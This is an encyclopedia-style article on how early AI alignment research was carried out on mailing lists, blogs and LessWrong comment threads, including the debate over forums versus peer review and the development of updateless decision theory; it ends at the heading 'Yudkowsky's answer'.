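# The role of blogs and comment threads in early AI alignment research

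## Where AI alignment research was published before 2016

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Universities, conferences and the companies that build large AI models all have people working on it now, but very few did before 2016. Most of the early research appeared on mailing lists, personal blogs and web forums, and participants worked out much of it in the replies. Participants and their critics still disagree about whether this setting helped ideas move faster and how it affected who got the credit, how carefully anyone checked the work, how open the group was to newcomers and which questions it took up.

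Until about 2014 most writers called the subject "Friendly AI", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher with no university education. They wrote about machines that did not exist yet. *Welcome, new contributors!*, a 2015 post that opened one of the later forums to new members, described the problem as making sure that machine intelligences understand and pursue the goals their developers intended, rather than a proxy for them. The solution had to work even for a machine that could outthink its developers and modify itself. With no such machine to test, people argued, invented thought experiments and in time wrote some mathematics, all of which they could share by email.

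Very few people did AI alignment research before 2016. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in July 2000. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a long history of the subject in 2012, described the institute as little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's own research for many years. Three other people worked with Yudkowsky on technical problems at various times between 2005 and 2007. In March 2012, Muehlhauser knew of only one other major institute with a main interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

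Most of these people held no academic post. Muehlhauser's account suggests this was because academics in "machine ethics" studied how to get ethical behavior out of fairly limited machines, or whether a machine could itself have moral value. Concern about far more capable AI was left to futurists who had met online, and the two groups had little contact. The Institute relied on donations, including $100,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel in 2006, so its staff did not need journal articles to keep their jobs, and they wrote few. By Muehlhauser's count, the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published in the previous eleven years. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University did have university careers, though neither worked in a computer science department.

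### The mailing lists

The oldest venue is the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its subscribers were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, and AI was one of their many interests. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable copy of the archive, mentions Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality and politics as other subjects. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Julian Assange all subscribed.

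Muehlhauser recounts a 1998 exchange that illustrates how discussion on the list could lead to longer written work. Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 other people to comment on a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, about machines that surpass human intelligence. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the list. Yudkowsky thought that one commenter, Max More, underestimated how different an AI would probably be from a human, and started drafting a response. By 2000 the draft had grown into "Coding a Transhuman AI", Yudkowsky's first long treatment of friendly machine superintelligence and one of the field's founding texts.

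Yudkowsky wanted a narrower conversation than the Extropians offered. The first message on a new mailing list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes the list as a split from the Extropians by people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, above all artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). SL4 had moderators from early on. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and added that advanced topics were usually preferred to another round of the basics.

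*History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, reports that Yudkowsky, who founded the SL4 mailing list, soon grew dissatisfied with it and often complained there about how badly its members reasoned. He tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence), then went largely quiet to do research. When the research went slower than he had hoped, he decided to teach reasoning first and look for researchers among the people he taught. Already in April 2003, according to a message to SL4, the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and a book on rationality might attract them.

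### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment, began in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main contributors. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily until 2009, on subjects from cognitive bias and quantum mechanics to metaethics and AI, and readers later called the essays "the Sequences". Muehlhauser explains why a project about AI wrote so much about human reasoning: if humanity gets only one attempt at building a superintelligence, it cannot learn by trial and error, so somebody has to get the answer right in advance. Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated on the blog in late 2008 how suddenly AI would overtake people.

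In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of a new community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. From early March any user with enough standing could post on LessWrong. In its review of 2009, the Institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment, through which many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute.

The larger audience mattered to people with technical ideas. A commenter in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4* had been very skeptical of Yudkowsky's plan to improve people's rationality, but conceded that it had suddenly produced a community that could discuss the commenter's ideas in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Previously, only one or two people had understood those ideas, even though the commenter ran an active mailing list.

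The same people posted in one venue after another. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows a fairly typical path. Dai, a programmer, posted to the Cypherpunks list from 1994 to 1996, to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. Dai also posted for twelve years to a list about the philosophy of possible worlds. On LessWrong in 2009, Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which says that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it learns which situation it is in.

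### Smaller technical venues and the decline of LessWrong

Some of the work appeared on the big sites late or not at all. The LessWrong discussions of decision theory led to a workshop and then to a private mailing list. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, wrote on their own blogs. A Google group for technical work opened in 2014.

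The most formal of these venues was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI launched publicly on 18 March 2015. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (MIRI, 2015) describes it as a place for technical discussion of problems in MIRI's research agenda. Many of its first users came from the private decision theory list or had written on LessWrong. According to the LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research*, they needed a separate site because academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

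The welcome post named six topics, including decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts not yet proved or refuted) and corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). The other three were how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, how it can trust a modified version of itself, and how a machine could learn human values. Moderators could close threads on general machine learning news, existential risk at large and "non-technical philosophizing".

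LessWrong was shrinking by then, though the date of the decline depends on the measure. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (2017), which uses Google's traffic data, reports 52.2 million pageviews in total and a general decline from early 2012. That is an average of about 18,000 pageviews a day, so the "over 15,000" a day that Deku-shrub and colleagues give for the site's peak must be too low. *Data Analysis of LW*, by a member of the team that later rebuilt the site, finds that most measures of activity peaked around 2011, held steady or fell slowly until 2015, and then collapsed in what the author calls the Great Decline of 2015–2017. The site nearly became a read-only archive. Posting, voting and reading recovered after the relaunch in late 2017, but commenting did not, which matters because so much of the site's thinking had taken place in the comments.

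Accounts of the cause differ a little. Deku-shrub and colleagues say that many core members stopped posting around 2013 because the community in the San Francisco Bay Area had grown and they were busy with other projects. They also say that MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research, and that prominent writers preferred their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject was allowed. The entry on LessWrong in the encyclopedia of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction in the same year. Both accounts may be true, since his fan fiction novel ran from 2010 to 2015. MIRI had also begun to hold research workshops, the first in November 2012 and three more by September 2013, so part of the technical discussion now took place in person. The Agent Foundations Forum lasted until 2018, when the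 AI Alignment Forum superseded it, according to another EA Forum entry.

### How a thread worked

On a mailing list every subscriber received every message, and a reply usually quoted the lines it answered. LessWrong worked differently, with software based on the open-source code of Reddit. A post went through these stages:

- A user published it. By spring 2010 this took at least 20 points of karma, the running total of votes on a user's posts and comments.
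- Other users commented below it and replied to one another, each reply attached to the comment it answered, so that a single post could carry several separate arguments at once. Replies also reached the commenter's inbox.
- Readers voted posts and comments up or down.
- Editors "promoted" some posts. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong* gives their criteria as substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance.

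At a journal, selected referees judge a text before it is published. On LessWrong, all the judging came after publication, and any registered reader could take part. Editors had some influence over what people noticed because they could promote posts. When a user asked in March 2009 whether short posts that only shared a link were acceptable, Yudkowsky answered in *Posting now enabled* (2009) that they were fine but might not get promoted. The site later had a separate Discussion section for lighter material. In *Data Analysis of LW*, the median post there is about 300 words, compared with about 1,000 in the main section.

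Users complained at length about faults in the site's comment and karma systems. In the *Spring 2010 Meta Thread* (2010), several objected that the site hid deep replies behind "continue" links, so that following one argument took many clicks and a text search of the page missed most of it. Another user worried about newcomers, whose first posts often ended with scores of −2 to −5. According to a comment in *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features*, a vote on a post counted for ten points of karma. If downvotes counted the same, a newcomer with only the 20 points needed to post would lose them all, and the right to post again, when a first post ended at −2.

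Muehlhauser corrected his 2012 history after a reader commented on it. In the first version, he wrote that the private decision theory list had become home to some of the most "advanced" work in decision theory in the world. The commenter begged him to stop using that word, since the claim was in many senses false. The commenter also objected to the next sentence, which credited Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on "timeless decision theory" with summarizing results of these discussions. The commenter pointed out that the paper presented Yudkowsky's own results, and that the discussions had produced the variants of updateless decision theory. Muehlhauser changed both sentences. He now describes the work as some of the "most interesting", says the paper summarizes some of Yudkowsky's "earlier results", and links to the newer ones on LessWrong.

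Commenters had less success with the description of Vinge. In two comments, readers asked for a mention that he had been a professor of computer science, in one case because people so often dismiss the risk from AI as science fiction. The post still introduces him as a novelist. Readers raised objections like these, and the author made the changes that seemed right to him, without an editor ruling on them. The post now contains only the revised sentences, but the originals survive on the page because commenters quoted them.

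A comment under *Original Research on Less Wrong* suggests Dai's analysis of the absent-minded driver as an example of original research on the site. The puzzle, about someone who cannot remember whether they have already passed a junction, was resolved in the comments on Dai's post.

### What survives of the record

Unlike laboratories and seminar rooms, forums often leave a dated record of who said what. That record has large gaps, and the largest is at the beginning.

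In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline he published soon after the history, Muehlhauser wrote that he had collected the Extropians messages from 1998 on because subscribers had agreed to keep earlier ones private. The year seems to be wrong, since a commenter who made a public mirror of the same archive found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it. *History/archive of list* (Freeman, 1996), a message to the list, explains the actual break. The "former" list was private, and nobody could forward a message without its author's permission, while the "current" one had a public web archive by July 1996. Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost", but added that one advantage of the old rule was that people could speak their minds with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it.

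The list's early messages may not be lost. In June 1999 another subscriber told Yudkowsky that only paying members could read the list in its early days and that no archive existed. Yudkowsky compared this to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, told him to relax because he had practically all of the messages since 1991 or 1992 and thought that at least a couple of other people did too. Publishing these private copies would require permission from everyone who wrote the messages.

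The later years are better preserved. The browsable copy started with 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. Its maker then added the successor list, bringing the total to 256,000, although one reader estimated a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. Most of the links in the old messages no longer work. SL4 was almost inactive by 2011, when a subscriber proposed closing it, but its messages remained readable on the web.

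Other work was not public. Muehlhauser writes that almost none of the technical research Yudkowsky and his collaborators did between 2005 and 2007 had been published, in part because the Institute did not want to speed up progress toward general AI before safety had caught up. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, the philosopher Gary Drescher posed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" on the decision theory list in April 2010, but because that list was also closed, the public first read of the problem in May 2011, in a post by Vladimir Slepnev.

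Any history based on the archives will have the same gaps. The first surviving message about an idea shows only that somebody had it by that date. A historian who had only the public forum would date Drescher's problem thirteen months late and might well credit the wrong person. The problem is worse for the Extropians list, because its closed years include 1995, when Bostrom joined, and Muehlhauser says that many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public first came up there. Nobody without More's copy can check which of those ideas came from someone else. The unpublished research of 2005 to 2007 is even harder to assess, because it could contain good results or several years of dead ends, and a count of publications would be the same either way. Even where everything is public, a list of posts misses a great deal. The timeline of Dai's writings mainly includes messages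 that started a thread, and its compilers warn that it probably omits substantive messages in threads that other people started.

Muehlhauser's history fills some of these gaps, but he wrote it as an insider, having become the Institute's executive director a few months earlier, in November 2011. He discloses this in the text and apologizes for treating Yudkowsky in more detail than Hanson or Bostrom, which he attributes to the fact that he and Yudkowsky work together. One commenter still thought it premature to elevate Yudkowsky "to the pantheon of history", and another compared the tone to a high school textbook. The passages unflattering to the Institute are probably the most reliable. They say that it was for years a vehicle for one man's research, and that Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" of 2001 was disorganized, invented its own vocabulary and cited hardly any of the relevant literature.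 Muehlhauser also claims that the decision theory threads had demonstrated the power of collaborative problem-solving over the internet, but he was raising money for the people in them, so the claim needs support from other sources.

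## The case for and against doing research in public threads

Researchers who posted on the forums often argued about whether they should write papers instead. They relied mostly on their own experience, which cannot settle the question, but some of their claims are specific enough to test against later evidence.

*Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum*, posted by LessWrong contributor Alyssa Vance in June 2012, lists eleven complaints against journals, most of them about delay and readership. Vance argued that papers take months or years to appear, that people outside universities usually can't get them, and that almost nobody reads them. She also thought that academia selects for conformity, and that its editors and referees are very strict but do the job badly. She could not remember a single informal philosophical argument in a paper that had convinced her. The existing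 ideas about Friendly AI had come out of conversations and mailing lists, and she expected the same approach to work again.

Another complaint was that papers state their conclusion at the top and then argue for it, which looked to LessWrong readers like deciding first and finding reasons afterwards. Researchers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, replied that they write the abstract last. Vance accepted this for experimental and mathematical papers but said she mainly had philosophy in mind.

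### What papers are for

Several academics thought Vance had compared the forums with the wrong thing. They said scientists hold their discussions in laboratories, at conferences and by email, not in journals, and that a paper is the archive of a discussion that ended long ago. One of them quoted a guide for graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory that describes a "Secret Paper Passing Network", in which a researcher with a new idea sends a rough draft to ten friends, who pass copies to their own friends. A shortened version appears in conference proceedings the following year, and the journal article comes out three years after the idea, when everyone who matters in the subfield has known about it for almost that long.

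If the guide is right, a forum saves well-connected researchers very little time but saves a great deal for people without those connections, who can read a public thread the day it is posted. So the main benefit of publishing in threads may have been openness, and the fair comparison for speed is with private drafts.

Muehlhauser answered Vance point by point in the LessWrong thread *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*. He agreed that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place outside papers. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Anna Salamon, and they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could because they agreed on a lot of background that nobody had written up. He meant this as reassurance that papers were not holding anyone back. It also casts doubt on the forums, since a newcomer could not have learned that background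 from LessWrong or a journal.

He still wanted the Institute to write papers. Busy scientists receive a steady stream of crank theories and use peer review to decide what to read. Writing for a journal also made him express himself more clearly and cite other people's work. Readers of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, by contrast, found "5 different ways to interpret every other paragraph" and no references to check. Referees had improved two of his book chapters, although some of their advice was useless. Papers had also brought important people to the subject, such as Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who both came to it through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He later noticed that he had not listed producing original research as a reason, and he declined to add it.

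Vance asked why the Institute could not simply write well-organized blog posts with citations. Muehlhauser thought this was harder than it sounded, at least for Yudkowsky. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for what a friendly AI should aim at, cites nothing, though it covers topics that philosophers had discussed for centuries. Another commenter worried that an author who skips the literature will repeat existing work. One LessWrong user described a probable example. Daniel Dewey had written a paper about "value learners", machines that work out what to value instead of starting with a fixed goal, but a doctoral thesis had contained the basic idea in about 2003. The user noticed the duplication because someone had linked to the thesis, but by then Dewey had already written his paper.

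The two sides also disagreed about conformity. A reader with a doctorate in experimental psychology considered academic conformity "more a feature than a bug", because it keeps out crackpots. A Hacker News reader thought that anyone who objects to conformity should not use a forum with upvotes and downvotes as the model. Muehlhauser had earlier argued, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, that journals would reach capable researchers who might never have heard of Yudkowsky. By 2012 he said he no longer agreed with that post, but one can doubt the value of journals and still share his earlier worry that talented outsiders would not read dozens of interlinked blog posts in an unfamiliar vocabulary.

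### One interested reader

People had defended refereeing on the ground that researchers would be overwhelmed by bad work without it. In *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017), Wei Dai replied that forum readers can easily spot a crank or an idea that others have already dealt with. They look at every post in their own specialty and use votes and comments to decide what else to read, so a good idea needs only one specialist to recognize it and comment for others to notice it. Dai added that commenters have a reason to be careful because everyone can see what they write, whereas journal referees are usually anonymous.

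The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had expressed a similar hope in *Waste papers*. He wanted permanent archives of researchers' discussions to replace papers altogether, and believed that a long enough discussion would be as reliable as a paper. But he assumed that the participants were serious researchers, which nobody on an open forum can guarantee.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each reader independently has a 30% chance of backing a good idea and a 5% chance of backing a bad one. Under Dai's rule, an idea passes if at least one reader backs it. With ten readers, about 97% of good ideas pass (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but so do about 40% of bad ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At a journal where two referees must both approve, and judge no better than the forum's readers, only 9% of good ideas pass (0.3 × 0.3), along with 0.25% of bad ones (0.05 × 0.05).

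The last column of the table is also based on the assumption that one idea in ten is good. The middle row is a compromise in which an idea needs two backers among the ten readers.

| Rule | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passing ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One backer among ten readers | 97% | 40% | 21% |
| Two backers among ten readers | 85% | 9% | 52% |
| Both of two referees | 9% | 0.25% | 80% |

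On these numbers, the thread loses hardly any good ideas, but four out of five ideas that pass are bad, so someone has to sort them again. Requiring one more backer removes most of the bad ideas and few of the good ones. Much of the thread's advantage comes from having more readers, and a journal could get some of that advantage by asking more people to review each idea.

The example depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is that readers judge independently. LessWrong showed readers the score and the earlier comments before they decided, and Dai's method relies on their using both. If all ten followed the first reader, 30% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones would pass, the same as with a single reader. One person could also vote more than once. A former LessWrong moderator described a user who ran many accounts, some to upvote his own comments and others to downvote people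 he disliked. The moderators could ban the accounts but could not reverse their votes.

The example also assumes that ten competent people read every post. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012) describes a 2006 trial in which the journal *Nature* opened 71 submitted articles to public comment, and 33 of them received none. With three readers instead of ten, 66% of good ideas pass. LessWrong readers were probably more willing to comment than *Nature*'s, but a post on difficult mathematics might well have had only three readers able to judge it.

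Other assumptions are unfair to the journal. A referee who spends hours on a paper should do better than someone skimming a post. If each referee had an 80% chance of recognizing good work, both would approve 64% of it. Authors can also resubmit elsewhere, and one contributor to a later discussion had a paper accepted on the sixth attempt. Five attempts would raise the 9% chance of acceptance to about 38%, though each may take months.

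### Who does the sorting

Dai claimed that cranks are easy to detect. An academic flatly denied this in the comments, writing that detecting them takes so much effort that academics had given up trying, as the commenter had on LessWrong itself. Dai suggested that a busy academic could read only posts with many votes or with praise from people they trusted. This would save the academic time, but the filter stops working if every specialist waits for others to vote first.

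Journals solve this problem by assigning reviewers. A commenter who had published one article said that two anonymous referees each wrote a couple of pages about it and found important flaws. If the commenter had only posted the article online, the same two people might have ignored it. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) cites an experiment in which the accuracy of solutions to problems rose from 39% to 78% after other people reviewed them. The post calls the experiment contrived, and the result is little evidence on whether review should come before or after publication. But it is a reason to worry about work that nobody reviews, which is more common where reviewing is voluntary.

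Forums also had to give people a reason to contribute. A commenter "close to the top of the LW heap" wrote under Dai's post that the joy of solving problems together might be a rationalization. Perhaps people really contribute for status, and come up with clever things to say only if others admire them for it. This was certainly true of the commenter, who found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. The same theory would explain why Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter novel had produced speculation about the plot and more fan fiction, but few new researchers, since people look for places to show off and the novel offered different ones.

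The commenter had made an exception for Dai, who supposedly came up with updateless decision theory alone. But Dai also reported being significantly motivated by status, and said the theory would probably not exist without the forums, which supplied both motivation and feedback.

This makes credit an incentive for research as well as a question of fairness. If people contribute ideas to earn status, LessWrong lost its means of rewarding them when its most admired members left. The commenter proposed a funnel, with popular writing at the wide end and research at the narrow end, and thought academic publication could be one of the rewards along the way. Dai worried that this would lead the community to count papers and citations, as academia does, because counting them is easier than judging whether a paper did any good.

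Somebody suggested that a funder could make grants based on mailing list discussions. Dai expected this to spoil the discussions, which probably worked as well as they did because no money depended on them. Dai preferred several institutions with different faults, so that they would not all miss the same ideas. An academic in the thread pointed out that staying outside academia hurts researchers' academic careers, because universities reward publication in respected journals, which is different from being well known. By that standard, Yudkowsky had published "basically nothing". Dai replied that the people working on AI safety at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind all knew of Yudkowsky's approach, which is true but does not address the point about careers.

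### Commenting as a way of doing research

Two years later, Dai defended comments on different grounds. *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) is about what an individual gains from writing them, whether or not forums are a good way for a field to communicate. Dai's best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums, but Dai was embarrassed to admit spending most working hours on other people's posts.

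The post gives several reasons why this might be productive:

- Commenting feels more like play than work, so it takes little willpower. Dai admits that this may not be true of most people.
- Anyone who reads a post in order to question it soon notices what they do not know, and the fear of asking a stupid question makes them learn it. A contest on one design for a question-answering AI, for example, led Dai to catch up on research by Stuart Armstrong that Dai had not been following.
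- Following many discussions at once lets a person combine partial ideas from different places. Dai gives updateless decision theory as an instance.
- An argument that starts as an answer to one post often turns out to apply more widely, and can become a post of its own.

This is weak evidence, because Dai is one unusually successful commenter, and people for whom the method failed would have had little reason to write about it. Some readers who liked the idea had reservations. John Maxwell, another frequent commenter, called forum participation a "guilty pleasure", although one reader had told him he had probably read more by Maxwell than by the philosopher William MacAskill. Someone who had debated the question with Maxwell thought that online activity could look productive while getting in the way of real work if it was not grounded in textbooks and literature reviews. Others pointed out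 that researchers at an institute can get many of the same benefits by talking to colleagues, which suggests that threads mattered most to people who, like Dai, worked alone.

One critic argued that in many fields ideas are common, and the valuable contribution is showing that one of them works, which can take far more solitary effort than writing a comment. A group could estimate a city's population by debate, but a census would settle it. Similarly, people can argue about whether a change would help a machine learning model learn faster, or they can make the change and see. This objection is weaker for the years before 2016, when alignment researchers had nothing to run such a test on, but it became stronger as laboratories built models people could experiment on.

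The same critic complained that two researchers may argue at length in a thread and end up agreeing, but "the resulting transcript is not great for future readers". Dai replied that nothing stops people from turning a thread into a post or a paper, and that academics often leave no public record of how they resolve their disagreements. The critic answered that in practice people did not write such summaries. A member of the LessWrong team expected a serious effort to encourage them within a year, but a user who later checked concluded that it had not really happened. The team mentioned a new tagging system and a yearly review of old posts, and one member said that every tool he had tried for condensing comments directly was clunky. Commenters on *Publish or perish*, a later appeal for more papers, were still complaining about sub-par forum posts.

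### One shared conversation

Threads can correct mistakes only if people see the corrections. Anna Salamon, who led the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, built an argument on this in 2016, during LessWrong's decline. She wrote that good writing was still appearing but the community no longer had a "single conversation". By this she meant a place where people reply to one another, share a vocabulary, build on arguments the group has accepted, and either correct or defend their claims when somebody points out an error.

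Such a conversation requires a set of posts that everyone can assume everyone else has read. Then a writer who ignores a strong objection can expect readers to bring it up. On scattered blogs, a writer can repeat a refuted argument to an audience that never saw the refutation. By Salamon's argument, Dai's claim that careless remarks hurt public commenters' reputations holds only if the people whose opinion they care about are reading the same thread.

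Several bloggers worried that if they copied their posts to LessWrong, search engines would rank the copy above the original and readers would have no reason to visit their sites. Other commenters wanted members to share the same reading again because it had kept out certain arguments. One missed the "LW consensus", which had let members tell newcomers who asked whether anything was real to "read the sequences" instead of debating them. But the same person remembered some original objections to the basics, and telling every critic to read hundreds of essays will discourage the critics who raise such objections too. The common background that let members build on one another's work probably also made the group harder to enter and slower to notice faults in its own assumptions.

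### The philosophers' case against refereeing

Unlike most people in these threads, the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright specialize in how science works. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), they conclude that journals should stop refereeing papers before publication, a conclusion Dai would like. Authors would put a paper online when they considered it ready and revise it in response to comments. Journals would then choose the best papers from those already online, with the help of referees.

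Heesen and Bright compare publishing with and without prior refereeing by how much knowledge each produces and how quickly. Refereeing takes up many hours that scientists could use for research, and while a paper waits, other people cannot build on it and may waste time duplicating it. Without refereeing before publication, scientists would still have a reason to share their results promptly, because credit goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. Heesen and Bright find no clear evidence that refereeing before publication has benefits to weigh against these drawbacks. They note that parts of mathematics and physics already work much as they propose, though they know of no detailed studies comparing the results.

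They think the evidence is too thin to favor either side on two questions: whether outsiders need the assurance that a paper has passed review, and whether anonymous review gives unknown authors a hearing they would not otherwise get. Both questions matter a great deal for alignment research, because its authors were mostly unknown to outsiders and wanted to be taken seriously by them.

Critics of such proposals concentrate on the second problem. Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse* argues that if scientists abolished journals and uploaded everything to online archives, readers would face a "discoverability nightmare". The article accepts a system without journals only if it has features including public comments and ratings. Simply Statistics objects that unknown authors can still get into journals, even though journals favor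 famous names, whereas without journals popularity would decide what people read. LessWrong had public comments and ratings, and its most popular writer had also founded the institute whose ideas the site discussed.

Heesen and Bright's argument only partly supports the forums. They would keep expert referees but move them to a later stage, while on LessWrong nobody had the job of refereeing at any stage. They also assume that being first in public earns credit from the people who decide scientific careers. A computer scientist who was the first to post an idea, but did so in a comment, might never get that credit.

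### Four predictions

The arguments lead to different expectations about what the archives, the expert reviews and the surveys should contain.

- If threads speed up research, substantive objections and improvements should appear within days or weeks of a post, and later work should build on them before a journal could have printed the original. Progress should also slow when the discussion moves to a private list or a workshop. If it does not, frequent contact among a few people was enough, as the academics who answered Vance would expect.
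- If a dated comment is enough to earn credit, later papers should name the people who first had an idea in a thread. If credit depends on formal publication, the papers will cite whoever wrote the idea up.
- If volunteer readers check work as well as referees do, outside experts who examine it later should find few serious errors or overlooked precedents that commenters had not already raised.
- If the shared reading closed the group off, its members should cite mainly one another even where academics had published on the same problem, and new contributors should come mostly from among existing readers. If the forums were as open as their supporters hoped, the share of outsiders among authors and citations should grow over time.

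## How a decision theory was built in comment threads, 2009 to 2014

The forums' work on decision theory is a good first test of these predictions because most of its steps survive as dated posts and comments. It is also a favorable test, because Muehlhauser and Dai both cited it as an example of what people could achieve by talking online, and it led to a paper with six authors.

The participants wanted a theory that an AI could use. People can copy a program, read its source code, or run it in advance, so an AI may have to deal with someone who already knows what it will choose, a situation that the standard theories of choice handle badly.

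### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The classic example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being that LessWrong users call Omega, which is very good at predicting people, shows you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is closed. Omega put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has left, and you now have to choose.

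Causal decision theory compares what your choices would cause. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains. Evidential decision theory compares how much you would expect to get if you learned you had made each choice. If Omega is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

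Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that favors taking one box. Evidential decision theory does, but he rejected it because of a puzzle called the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Under evidential decision theory, a person should not smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it. Yudkowsky considered this "even crazier" than taking both boxes.

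Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, invented a harder puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You learn the rules only after the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now, so both standard theories recommend refusing. But anyone who heard about the game before the flip would want to be the kind of person who pays.

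### Dai's post

Yudkowsky had mentioned his own "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong but had not published it. One reader asked the people who kept using the name what exactly they thought they were talking about. In August 2009 Wei Dai gave up waiting and posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which opens by saying there was little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so Dai had tried to combine ideas from the forum with "a few of my own".

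Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes everything the AI remembers and observes as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S. If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of S, then the output of S for the input "heads" determines both what the AI does when it sees heads and what Omega predicts. The AI should therefore choose the output that makes the whole program go best, averaged over the ways the world might be. People came to call the theory updateless because the AI does not first discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

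Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of Python. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads and it pays, it loses the $100. If the coin lands tails and Omega predicts that it would have paid, it gains $10,000. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

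An AI that updates on the coin flip does much worse. After seeing heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, compares paying nothing with paying $100, and refuses to pay. Omega predicts this refusal, so the AI gets no prize if the coin lands tails.

Dai said only that the prediction had to be accurate enough. To find out how accurate it had to be, suppose Omega is right with probability p, whatever the AI's policy is.

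- Paying gives ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p.
- Refusing gives ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p.

Paying is better when Omega's accuracy, p, is above 0.505. On average, paying is $50 worse than refusing if Omega guesses at random, but $950 better if Omega is right 60% of the time.

An updateless AI can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white, and before each draw the AI states the probability of red. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers. Updateless reasoning and Bayesian updating differ when something in the world depends on what the AI would have done in a situation it is not in.

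The theory also had strange consequences, including one that Yudkowsky called a huge bullet to bite, even by his standards. He imagined a coin flip that determines how many copies of you are made. On tails, one copy wakes up in a red room. On heads, one wakes up in a red room and an enormous number wake up in green rooms. Someone who wakes up in a red room might feel nearly certain of tails, because on heads almost every copy would see green. An updateless agent still acts as if the chance of tails were 50%.

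Dai admitted that two large pieces were missing, because nobody knew how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs or how to reason under logical uncertainty. To get around the second problem, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow estimates what follows from each output.

### Yudkowsky's answer

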